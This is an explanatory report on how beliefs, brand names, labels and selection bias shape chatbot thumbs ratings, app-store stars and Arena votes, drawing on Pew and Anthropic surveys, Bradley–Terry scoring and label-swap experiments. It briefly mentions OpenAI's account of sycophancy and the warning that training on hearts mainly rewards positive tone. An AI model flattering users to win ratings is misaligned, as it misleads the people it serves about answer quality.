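# How public beliefs about chatbots affect user ratings and arena votes

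## What chatbot ratings record and how beliefs can enter them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. Most chatbots let users give ratings by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, giving the app one to five stars, or choosing the better of two answers. Developers train new models on these ratings and consult them before a release. The public mostly sees the ratings as star averages and as leaderboards, which rank models by how often people prefer their answers.

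Someone who rates a reply from ChatGPT usually knows that it came from ChatGPT, has heard things about it, and has used it or a rival before. The beliefs they bring can change the rating even if the answer stays the same, so a rating doesn't measure only the answer. How much influence these beliefs can have depends first on what the person sees when rating.

### The main kinds of rating

The simplest rating is a thumbs up or down on a single answer, given by someone who has just read it in a product they chose. This is a named rating, meaning that the person knows which product they are judging, though perhaps not the exact version of the model behind it. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's buttons as they stood in May 2023. Pressing a thumb opened a text box for comments, and users who asked for a second attempt at an answer could mark it as better,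 worse or the same. In the paper's survey of 526 ChatGPT users, 76% had pressed a thumb and 29% had written a comment. These shares are not representative of ordinary users, because the researchers sought out people who had given feedback. Within the sample, daily users were more likely to press the thumbs.

Most answers get no reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a heart. When a user does rate an answer in one of Anthropic's business products, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it, under the terms in its *Is my data used for model training?* page. OpenAI may also use the entire conversation when a user rates an answer, even if the user has opted out of training.

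ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks them to choose one. A forum post, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes the accompanying message: "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." The rater therefore knows the product, but neither answer is labeled with a model name. Google runs similar votes in AI Studio, its site for developers.

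Companies also run A/B tests, in which they randomly assign live users to different versions and compare what the groups do. The users may never notice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company runs small A/B tests before a release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Han and colleagues tested three versions of Meta AI, with at least a million prompts per version, and counted heart reactions. One version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. The brand could not explain the difference, because everyone in the test was talking to Meta AI.

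An arena is a public site where people compare answers from two models and vote. The best-known one opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the voting procedure. In this blind vote, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the names appear only after the visitor votes. Visitors can also choose two models by name and vote on their answers, but those votes don't count toward the public ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Some of the unnamed models are versions that companies have not yet released and that run under codenames.

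Arena describes its voters as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but the prompts lean towards developers' interests. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of those cases. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign of arbitrary choices, though some voters may have preferred the friendlier greeting.

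Arena votes can be partly blind. Sun, Huang and colleagues (*DSArena*, 2026) built and studied a specialist arena for data analysis in which the user picks one of the two models and the site picks the other. The site then shuffles the two reports and hides the models' names until the vote. A user who picks a favourite therefore knows it is one of the two models, but not which report it wrote.

App-store stars are at the other extreme, since raters see the product's name and logo. The stars cover the whole app, including sign-up, speed and crashes as well as the answers. Apple states that only people who downloaded an app through the App Store can rate it there. According to Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses*, developers can prompt a user for a rating up to three times in 365 days, and Apple advises them to ask when users are most likely to feel satisfied. Developers can also reset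 the average when they release a new version. On Android phones, a new version does not reset the score, but according to Google's *View and analyze your app's ratings and reviews*, the displayed score gives more weight to recent ratings. Each user there has one rating, which they can change at any time.

### Relative and absolute judgements

When users choose which of two answers is better, they make a relative judgement. A thumbs up or down, or a star rating, is an absolute judgement of whether something is good enough, so the user needs a standard to compare it with. Psychologists call this standard a reference point.

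Arena collects both comparative and absolute judgements. Voters can choose a winner, declare a tie or press "both are bad", which is an absolute judgement. Users complained that ChatGPT's two-answer prompt had no such button. In *Stupid Feature*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user objected to having to choose between two wrong answers. A forced choice records a preference, so anyone who reads the data later cannot see that neither answer was useful.

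Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, express the difference in a small model of an arena vote. Each answer has a perceived quality, and each voter has a threshold. If both answers fall below the threshold, the voter presses "both are bad". Otherwise the voter prefers the answer with the higher perceived quality. The threshold strongly affects how often voters press "both are bad" but has much less effect on which answer wins. This fits their finding that "both are bad" votes on unchanged models rose over time, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes in 2024 showed no trend. A higher threshold can still change the winner's share if the comparisons it removes from the decisive votes differ from the rest.

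### The Bradley–Terry formula

Arena turns its votes into a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Every model gets a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The 400 is a convention from Elo, the rating system for chess players. When two models have equal ratings, the exponent is zero and each wins half the time. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead wins 10 times for every loss. A computer finds the ratings that make the actual votes most likely.

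Chatbot Arena began with Elo's method, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. Arena switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, reasoning that most models stay the same after release, so the order of the votes should not matter. It counted a draw as half a win and half a loss. That treats a draw as evidence that two models are equally good, but draws seem to depend more on the question than on the models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of arena votes in which 30–40% were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions, and hardly more likely when the two models had similar ratings.

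The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating leaves all the predictions the same. A Bradley–Terry rating therefore cannot show whether any model on the list is good enough for a particular use.

The Elo scale can measure how much a model's name affects votes. Suppose two models give equally good answers, and voters who see no names split 50:50. If 60% choose the more famous company's model when names are shown, the odds of choosing it rise from 1 to 60/40, or 1.5. Under the Elo formula, the name therefore adds 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points, to the rating difference.

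The 60:40 split is hypothetical, but 70 points would be a large difference. In the same December 2023 post, Arena reported a 49-point gap between two releases of GPT-4 and was surprised enough to put the older release back online and collect new votes. A fixed bonus also changes the vote less when the models are unequal. A model that trails by 200 points wins 24% of the time, and a 70-point bonus raises that to about 32%, a gain of eight percentage points, compared with ten for evenly matched models.

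### Four parts of a rating

Chen and colleagues needed only perceived quality and a threshold, because their voters saw no names and they had only the votes that people chose to cast. Two more parts extend the model to other ratings. Let q be the quality the person perceives, n the shift that the name causes, r the reference point, and s the chance that the person rates at all. Then a person who rates gives

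- a thumbs-up to a single answer if q + n > r
- a vote for A over B if q_A + n_A > q_B + n_B

and the verdict enters the data with probability s. The reference point is missing from the second line because it applies equally to both answers. The name shift cancels in the same way whenever both answers carry the same name.

| Rating | Name shift (n) | Reference point (r) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs and app-store stars | acts in full | acts in full |
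| Two unnamed answers inside ChatGPT | same for both, cancels | cancels |
| A/B test, difference between groups | same in every group | same in every group |
| Arena, choice of a winner | absent unless the voter guesses | mostly cancels |
| Arena, "both are bad" | absent unless the voter guesses | acts in full |
| Arena, models picked by name | acts, and can differ | mostly cancels |

The table has no column for s because none of the designs removes it. Someone always decides whether to press the button, which creates selection into rating, so the people and moments that produce ratings are not typical of all use.

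A brand affects n by definition. It can also affect q, since someone who trusts a company may check its answer less carefully and miss a mistake. These two effects look alike to an outside observer. Brands presumably also affect s, because people who distrust a company are less likely to have its app.

News can change three of the parts. A story about a chatbot's embarrassing failure may lower n for that company. A story about a rival's breakthrough may raise r, so that an answer that would have pleased people last month now looks poor compared with what they have heard is possible. Either story may also lead people to leave app store ratings when they would otherwise never have rated anything. That changes s, and it can move a star average even though nobody has changed their mind about any answer.

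Experience probably affects mostly r, as people get used to better answers, but it also affects q, because practice teaches people where errors tend to be. In Chen and colleagues' model, a voter can become pickier by raising the threshold or by looking harder, and a "both are bad" vote looks the same in both cases.

Hiding the chatbots' names addresses only one of the ways beliefs can affect votes. A voter who has read for a year that AI is about to surpass human experts still brings that expectation to a blind vote, and can choose "both are bad" when neither answer meets it.

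### Belief, taste and quality

The q in the model is quality as someone perceives it. Quality here means how well an answer serves the person's purpose in asking, whether or not they like it. Correctness is a large part of quality whenever the question has a right answer. OpenAI's list of what it considers when it sets up training has separate entries for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. An answer can have some of these properties without the others. For instance, it can explain a tax rule accurately but be useless to somebody who asked which form to fill in, or it can be pleasant but wrong.

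User ratings tend to reflect how much people liked a response, and some kinds of rating do so strongly. Users of Meta's chatbot tend to give hearts in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which they bond with the AI, and they often leave one as a friendly way to end a chat. Han and colleagues warn that a model trained to predict hearts would mainly capture positive tone if used alone.

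Someone who presses the heart because they prefer a warm answer to a dry one with the same content is expressing a taste, not making a mistake about the answer. If they came for encouragement, the warmth may even be what they wanted. Their preference leads to an error about quality only when the tone makes them accept a false statement or overlook a missing step.

It is often hard to tell a bias from a reasonable preference. Sun and colleagues compared the votes on their data-analysis arena with the choices of three AI judges, and the human voters favoured reports with more figures more often than the AI judges did. The voters may have been swayed by attractive charts, but charts are also a good part of a report's purpose for someone who has to present the results.

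Beliefs about AI, unlike tastes, can be true or false. "This company's model is the best at code" and "ChatGPT has got worse since the spring" are beliefs, while a preference for short answers is a taste. Researchers can separate the effects of beliefs and tastes on ratings by changing one thing at a time. If they change only the stated source of an answer, any change in its rating is a label effect, which comes from what people believe or feel about the source. If they hide the source and change only the tone, any difference in ratings is mostly due to taste.

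A label effect is not necessarily a mistake either. A patient who cannot check a chatbot's account of a drug interaction has good reason to give some weight to its maker's record, just as they would with a doctor. If their belief about the maker is accurate, the name improves their guess about the answer. But the rating still partly reflects the company's reputation, which makes it harder to use for comparing answers. A developer who trains on such ratings will reward answers partly for the company name shown above them.

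## What the public thinks chatbots can do

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults about AI. Its report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026), found that 49% use a chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT. It also found that 16% expect AI to be good for society over the next 20 years, while 40% expect it to be bad.

Many people use a technology they expect to do harm. Someone can worry about job losses and still think ChatGPT wrote them a good cover letter, and their rating of the letter depends mostly on how good they think it is. Pollsters ask a lot about chatbots' effects on society and much less about how well they answer.

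### Which chatbots people use

Pew changed its question between surveys. In August 2024 it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had *ever used* one, and 33% of all adults said yes. In 2026 it asked everyone whether they *ever use* one, and 49% said yes. A person who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could say yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the rise probably understates how many more people have tried a chatbot. Pew also stopped screening out people who had heard nothing about chatbots, which could push the figure up, but few of them are likely to be users. The early 2025 figure for ChatGPT alone, 34%, also counts anyone who had ever used it, so the same caution applies.

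The other brands are far behind. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found that 24% of adults use Google's Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok, 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai. Pew asked only half the sample, about 2,560 people, about each of these brands. It asked about use, not recognition, so many people may know the name Claude without having used it.

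Roughly nine in ten chatbot users use ChatGPT, and many of them presumably judge other chatbots against it. Most adults have never used Claude or Grok and know them only by hearsay, if at all. If an experimenter shows them an answer labeled with one of those names, any effect of the name on their rating has to come from what they have heard.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots are less certain than Pew's margin of error of 1.6 percentage points suggests. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults in a May 2026 Elon University poll had used a large language model in the past week. In Pew's survey, 34% used a chatbot several times a week or more. The surveys were three months apart, so growth can't plausibly explain the gap. Estimates from 2025 also disagree. Elon put weekly use at 52% early that year, while a YouGov survey cited in Brookings'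 *How are Americans using AI* found that 28% used AI tools at least weekly. The pollsters reached different people and asked about different things ("chatbots", "large language models", "AI tools"). Pew and Elon do agree that use is growing.

### Present and future ability

The questions Pew has published from this survey don't cover how well chatbots do particular tasks. In the closest one, Pew asked people who don't use chatbots about their reasons. Of these non-users, 45% said a major reason was that they don't trust chatbots to give accurate information, and another 30% called this a minor reason. The 45% amount to about 23% of all adults, and because they don't use chatbots, they don't give answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

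Chatbot users think better of the answers than the public as a whole does. Among users, 58% say chatbots make them better informed and 10% say less informed. Thumbs ratings come from users, so they leave out many of the people with the lowest opinion of chatbots and are probably higher than ratings from the whole public would be. This matters if someone takes a high approval rate as the public's opinion, but much less when a developer compares two versions of a model on the same users.

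In November and December 2025, Anthropic asked nearly 52,000 Americans about AI's ability at specific tasks, as part of a new survey series called the Anthropic Public Record. It published the first results in June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy*, a blog post on oracore.dev, 75% of respondents rated AI as good as or better than humans at research, but only 44% did so for service and support. If those figures are right, people's opinions of AI's ability vary by task, and the same person may expect a lot from a chatbot that summarises studies but little from one that handles a refund.

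A high opinion of what chatbots can do now could raise or lower a rating. Someone who thinks chatbots are excellent researchers may skim an answer and miss a false citation, or may notice it and rate the answer more harshly than someone who expected mistakes. Because a survey of opinions can't show which effect is larger, researchers would need an experiment in which people rate answers.

Groups of people disagree much more about what AI will be able to do in the future. In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff. It listed eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make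 a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, according to Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the report. This agreement suggests that they would judge an ordinary answer by similar standards, though nobody in the survey rated one. If people instead judged today's answers by their forecasts, Anthropic's employees ought to be much harsher raters than the public.

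The survey methods make this agreement less certain. The public sample came from an opt-in online panel, so it misses adults who aren't online. The public could answer "don't know", and 12–21% did, depending on the question. The percentages exclude those people, so the 39% is a share of adults who had an opinion. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

The groups also differ in how much time they say AI saves them. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes them a quarter of the usual time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment. Anthropic's researchers conclude that the groups differ in their experience of AI's abilities, but probably not in how they think the labour market works.

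### Trust in companies and fears for society

Americans don't much trust the companies that make chatbots. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 8% had quite a bit or a great deal. In Anthropic's Public Record, 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

These questions are about responsibility, and a person can consistently think that OpenAI is reckless and that ChatGPT is the best product on the market. Distrust can still lower a rating when the model is named, since some people won't give five stars to a company they dislike. But it can affect a vote between two named models only if the voter trusts one company more than the other. Neither survey question measures that difference, and Pew asked about US companies as a group. Experiments that vary a model's stated country of origin come closer to measuring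 it.

Opinions about AI's effect on society are gloomier still, and poll results are more consistent on them than on use. Pew found in February that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, the AP-NORC Center found that 64% thought so, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The same month, an AI sentiment index from Axios and the polling firm CivicScience, based on a survey of more than 7,300 adults, stood at 42 out of 100, which is on the negative side (Berkowitz, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, 2026). In the Public Record, job loss was the most common fear in every state.

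People answering survey questions about AI may not have chatbots in mind. When Pew Research Center asked respondents to name the first type of AI they think of, 29% mentioned chatbots, 8% robots or science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 6% generative AI or large language models (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). Even if the last group is added to the first, only about a third were thinking of the kind of product that users rate with thumbs or stars. Someone who says AI will be bad for society may therefore be thinking of science-fiction robots rather than judging the quality of a chatbot's answers.

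Adults under 30 are the heaviest chatbot users, at 66%, and also the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to harm society. Among those aged 65 and over, 23% use chatbots and 35% expect harm. This is further evidence that fear for society doesn't keep people away from chatbots. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, described this "dual sentiment" in an interview with Wiblin, saying that people are willing to use AI for daily chores while they worry about its effect on society.

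Fear may still affect who leaves ratings. Some people who object to AI on principle will never install a chatbot, and others may leave a one-star review in protest.

Most of these surveys cover only the United States, but Anthropic has interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages about what they want from AI, whether they are getting it and what they fear. An AI interviewer asked everyone the same set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to their replies. All the participants already used Claude, which 6% of US adults use. The interviews are therefore a good source on what Claude's users hope for but, despite the large sample, a poor one on whether, for example, Brazilians expect more of chatbots than Germans do.

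### How people judge ability from a few answers

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything, so people try a few questions and guess how it would do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these guesses. Each participant saw a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The change in the estimate measures how far the participant generalised from the answer they saw to the original question.

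The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. The researchers didn't name any model, so brand didn't affect people's estimates. When they paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. To find pairs that did change people's estimates, the researchers ran the survey in stages and trained a small language model after each one to predict which pairs would work. They collected 18,972 examples in total. Beliefs changed for 43% of the pairs in a final test set, which the researchers had balanced between promising and unpromising pairs.

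A program could predict from the text of the questions when people would revise their estimates, so the revisions follow a pattern. Vafa and colleagues compare this pattern to the way people judge one another's expertise. For example, someone who can answer college physics questions can probably do elementary maths, but may know nothing about Japanese literature. Such inferences work well for people but less well for language models, which can succeed at a hard task and fail at one that looks easier.

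The paper expresses the consequence in a formula. Let t(x) be 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let h(x) be the share of a user's questions that are x. Then the share of correct answers the user gets is

Σ h(x) · t(x)

added up over all questions. An ordinary benchmark fixes h in advance, so a model that gets more questions right always scores higher. Real users choose their own questions, and they choose according to what they believe the model can do. One simple version of this is a user who asks only the questions where their confidence is above some threshold.

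A better model can give worse results if users overestimate what it can do. In the paper's example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is normally taught first. Suppose a user works out that the first model is only good for arithmetic and asks it nothing else, so every answer is right. The second model's success at arithmetic persuades the user that it can do all mathematics, so they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, and a third of the answers are wrong. The second model is at least as good on every question, but it would probably get more thumbs-down.

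Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with real models. Larger models served people better when the stakes were low, but smaller ones did better when the stakes were high, because a few good answers had made people too confident in the largest models. The models tested, including GPT-4, are long out of date, and newer ones may have fewer strange gaps in ability, but the way people generalise from a few answers probably changes more slowly.

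The user in the example can judge every answer fairly and still rate the better model lower, because their beliefs about the models affected which questions they asked each one. Blind arena votes avoid this problem because both models receive the same question, but thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a product don't. If approval falls after a release, it may be because users have started asking for harder things.

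People also judge ability from the way an answer looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions. They compared people's confidence that a model's answer was right with the model's confidence, measured from its internal probabilities, and called the difference the calibration gap. In a hypothetical case where the model's confidence is 70% and readers' confidence is 85%, the gap is 15 points. The researchers also measured how well people could distinguish the model's right answers from its wrong ones, compared with the model itself.

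People tended to overestimate accuracy when they read the explanations that models write by default. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved on both measures. So part of the overconfidence comes from the text rather than from prior beliefs. Hiding the model's name doesn't remove this part, because blind voters still see the long explanation.

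People can be overconfident in this way even when their only task is to check claims. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true, either unaided or with retrieved evidence, a model's explanation, or both. Unaided, they had low confidence in their verdicts. With help, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, both when they were right and when they were wrong. Overall, the time they spent had almost no correlation with their accuracy. Users who rate a chatbot's answer after a quick read are unlikely to do better.

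### Whether news changes these beliefs

The share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 48% in February 2026. It is harder to establish whether this changed what they believe about AI.

In Pew's figures, 29% of adults who had heard a lot about AI expected it to be good for them personally, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. The share expecting harm was 31% in both groups. The difference was in the share who weren't sure, which was 12% among those who had heard a lot and 24% among those who had heard a little. People who have heard a lot are also younger and richer, and they may well use chatbots more. Any of these could explain their optimism, so the figures don't show that information makes undecided people optimistic. Pew's phrase "heard or read" also covers friends, colleagues and adverts as well as the news.

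Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% to 44%, but the share with little or no confidence in AI companies was 59% at both dates. This is some evidence that coverage as a whole did not make people more or less trusting.

Average confidence in AI companies did not change, but the parties moved in opposite directions. In 2024 Democrats and Republicans had about the same confidence in these companies. By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked it. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI shifted even more. The share of Democrats without it rose by 20 points to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which is a more likely cause than chatbots' behavior. Partisan news may also have contributed, but Pew's figures can't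 separate its influence from the election's.

Beliefs about ability can shift faster. Anthropic's pollster repeated the August questions with 7,613 adults in late September 2026, and the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change in any answer. News about AI may well explain the rise, but the second survey used a new sample, so it can't show that any individual changed their mind, or why.

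In the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, participants saw an answer to a question they hadn't asked, much as a newspaper reader sees a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake. Most of the randomly chosen answers did not change what people expected on another question. By analogy, a story about invented legal citations might make readers doubt a chatbot's legal answers but not its recipes. A real story could cause broader doubt, because it includes the company's name and an interpretation of the mistake, and the experiment included neither.

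None of these studies tracks the same people from reading a news story to changing a belief to giving a rating. Pew and Anthropic measured beliefs without controlling what people read, and Vafa and colleagues controlled what people saw but collected no ratings. Researchers could test the whole sequence by showing randomly chosen people a story about a named chatbot, asking what they now expect of it, and then having everyone rate the same answers, half of them with the name hidden. Without such an experiment, it is hard to tell whether a change in app-store ratings after a news event, as in March 2026, comes from a lower opinion of the answers or from anger at the company.

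## How a model's name or description changes the judgement of an answer

A researcher can test whether a chatbot's name changes what people think of its answers by showing everyone the same answer and varying only the name. Suppose 2,000 people read one explanation of a tax rule. The researcher tells a random half that ChatGPT wrote it and the rest that Grok did. If 70% of the ChatGPT group and 62% of the Grok group press thumbs-up, the estimated label effect is eight percentage points. Everyone read the same text, and random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so only the label and chance can explain the gap.

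Ordinary ratings can't isolate the effect of a model's name, because ChatGPT's users and Grok's users are different people who ask different questions and get different answers. A blind test, such as the one that let people compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, can show which answers people prefer, but measuring the effect of the names would also take a matching test with the names visible.

### Swapping the labels on two answers

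For votes between two answers, the best version of the experiment is a crossed-label design. One group sees answer A under name X and answer B under name Y. Another group sees the same answers with the names swapped, and a third sees no names. With q for perceived quality and n for the name's shift, as before, people vote for A when

- q_A + n_X > q_B + n_Y, with the original labels
- q_A + n_Y > q_B + n_X, with the labels swapped

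Swapping the labels changes A's lead by 2(n_X − n_Y), and the difference in quality cancels out. Both groups see labels, so if labels make people read more suspiciously in general, that affects both alike.

These experiments need more votes than one might expect. The usual formula for the number of votes in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares voting for A in the two groups. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. To detect a shift from 50% to 55%, a researcher needs about 1,560 votes per group. A five-point shift is worth about 35 points on Arena's rating scale, so it's large enough to matter. Detecting a shift half that size takes four times as many votes.

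Swapping the labels between the two answers greatly reduces the number of votes the experiment needs. If a name raises an answer's win rate from 50% to 55%, giving that name to the rival answer should lower the win rate to about 45%. The researcher can then test for a gap of ten points instead of five, which takes only about 390 votes per group.

All these figures assume independent votes. Five votes from one person provide less information than one vote each from five people, because someone who distrusts a company will probably distrust it all five times. If each person casts five votes and the correlation between them is 0.1, each group needs about 2,190 votes instead of 1,560, from some 440 people.

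A famous name could also help an answer in arena votes but hurt it in thumbs ratings. This could happen if the name makes people think better of the answer and also expect more of it. The higher standard would count against the answer in a thumbs rating, but it would cancel out in a vote, where people compare two answers with each other.

### One model under two descriptions

The idea that a description can change how people experience an AI system comes from research on placebos, treatments such as sugar pills that help patients only because they expect to be helped. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some participants that an AI would watch them through their webcam and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. There was no AI, and everyone got puzzles of the same difficulty.

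In an experiment with 369 people, those who believed they had AI support expected to do better. In another, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed AI and rated their own performance higher with it. The number of errors did not differ significantly in either experiment.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Michalco and colleagues, in which people saw other players' ratings of a video game before playing it. Good ratings could raise the players' own ratings if the game lived up to them, but players rated it more harshly if it didn't. A flattering description can therefore lower the ratings of a poor product.

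An unflattering description of an AI system may not lower people's expectations of it. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, told some participants that an AI system had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, and told others the opposite. The 64 participants then tried to recognise letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, again with no actual AI involved. Both groups expected to do better with the system switched on, and an online repeat with 95 people confirmed that the negative description didn't lower expectations. Most people apparently already believed that AI helps.

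Both of these studies asked people about their own performance at a task. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, came closer to a chatbot rating. They offered 365 people in the United Kingdom a choice of two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Both were called "GREGALE" to avoid using real brands. A randomly chosen 173 participants also saw energy grades like those on European fridges, with an F for the five-star chatbot and a B for the three-star one. All participants got the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, whichever chatbot they picked.

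The energy grades raised the share of people who picked the three-star model from 4.7% to 39.3%. Among those who had seen the grades, Klesel and Messer then compared the 105 people who picked the five-star model with the 68 who picked the three-star model.

| | Chose five stars, grade F | Chose three stars, grade B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction (median) | 6.00 | 5.33 |
| Perceived quality (median) | 5.33 | 5.00 |
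| Number of prompts (median) | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The differences in satisfaction and quality were statistically significant, while the number and length of the prompts hardly differed. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who chose five stars would be more satisfied about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, and it may be one. But the experimenters only randomised who saw the energy grades, and these 173 people chose their own model and therefore its description. People who give up two stars to save electricity may differ from people who don't, and some may dislike AI's energy use enough to be less happy with any chatbot. The grades had more influence on people with strong pro-environmental attitudes, which suggests that the groups did differ. Choosing a model also makes people aware of what they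 gave up, which wouldn't happen if a computer had assigned the model.

Comparing everyone who saw the grades with everyone who didn't would keep the benefit of randomisation. The share of people using the three-star model was about 33 percentage points higher in the group with grades, so if the description lowers satisfaction, that group's average should be lower by about a third of the full effect. This still wouldn't be a clean test, because a grade of F might itself lower satisfaction with the five-star model. Assigning the stars at random would be simpler and more convincing.

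The participants never saw the word "small" or any of the names that companies give their cheaper models, such as "mini" or "Flash". A product name probably has a weaker effect than a rating of three stars out of five, because it only implies that a model is worse, while the rating makes this explicit.

### Answers labeled as human or AI

Researchers have done much more work on labels that attribute a text to a person or an AI. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used the full crossed-label design. Haverals and Martin took 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial quarrel on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 AI models compared pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the intended style, such as science fiction or Cockney slang.

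| Labels shown | People who chose GPT-4's text | AI judges that chose GPT-4's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's versions when they didn't know who had written them. That preference disappeared under correct labels and grew when GPT-4's text was labelled as human-written. The preference for GPT-4's text was 13.7 points higher with swapped labels than with correct ones. Swapping counts the label's effect twice, so the difference has to be halved, which puts the effect of the human label at about 48 rating points on Arena's scale. That is close to the gap between the two GPT-4 releases that surprised Arena.

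Some of those 48 points may be due to Queneau's name, since the labels read "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plainer labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar effect, but only with AI judges. It is less certain how much people would favour an unknown human writer.

One of the styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, here "e". Queneau's translator kept to the rule, while GPT-4's version broke it nine times. The human label didn't help GPT-4's version, which 12 of 31 people chose under the correct label and 6 of 33 chose under the human one. These numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the idea that labels matter less when readers can check an answer for themselves. Label effects would then be weaker for code, which readers can run, than for a poem.

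Revealing the author seems to have a smaller effect for ordinary questions. *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025) used 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow, ranging from how to undo a change in a programming tool to what started the Second World War. Each of 846 participants saw up to five questions, with a human answer and an AI answer side by side. A random half were told which was which.

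People chose the human answer 29% of the time without labels and 33% of the time with them. The paper's title overstates this result, because people favoured the AI answers even when they knew which answers were which. The AI answers were also longer on average, which may have helped them.

A shift of about four points is near the limit of what a study of this size can detect. Parshakov and colleagues report it as statistically significant, but they calculated their margins of error by grouping participants by gender. That method needs many groups to be reliable, and they had three at most. A simple comparison of the two percentages also suggests a real difference, though it doesn't account for each person answering several questions. The paper also reports that only men reacted to the labels, but this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

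Readers of fiction and poetry show a similar dislike of the AI label. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes experiments in which people rated creative writing produced by ChatGPT. Those who were told that AI was involved gave ratings 6.2% lower on average across the experiments, and found the same text less authentic and enjoyable.

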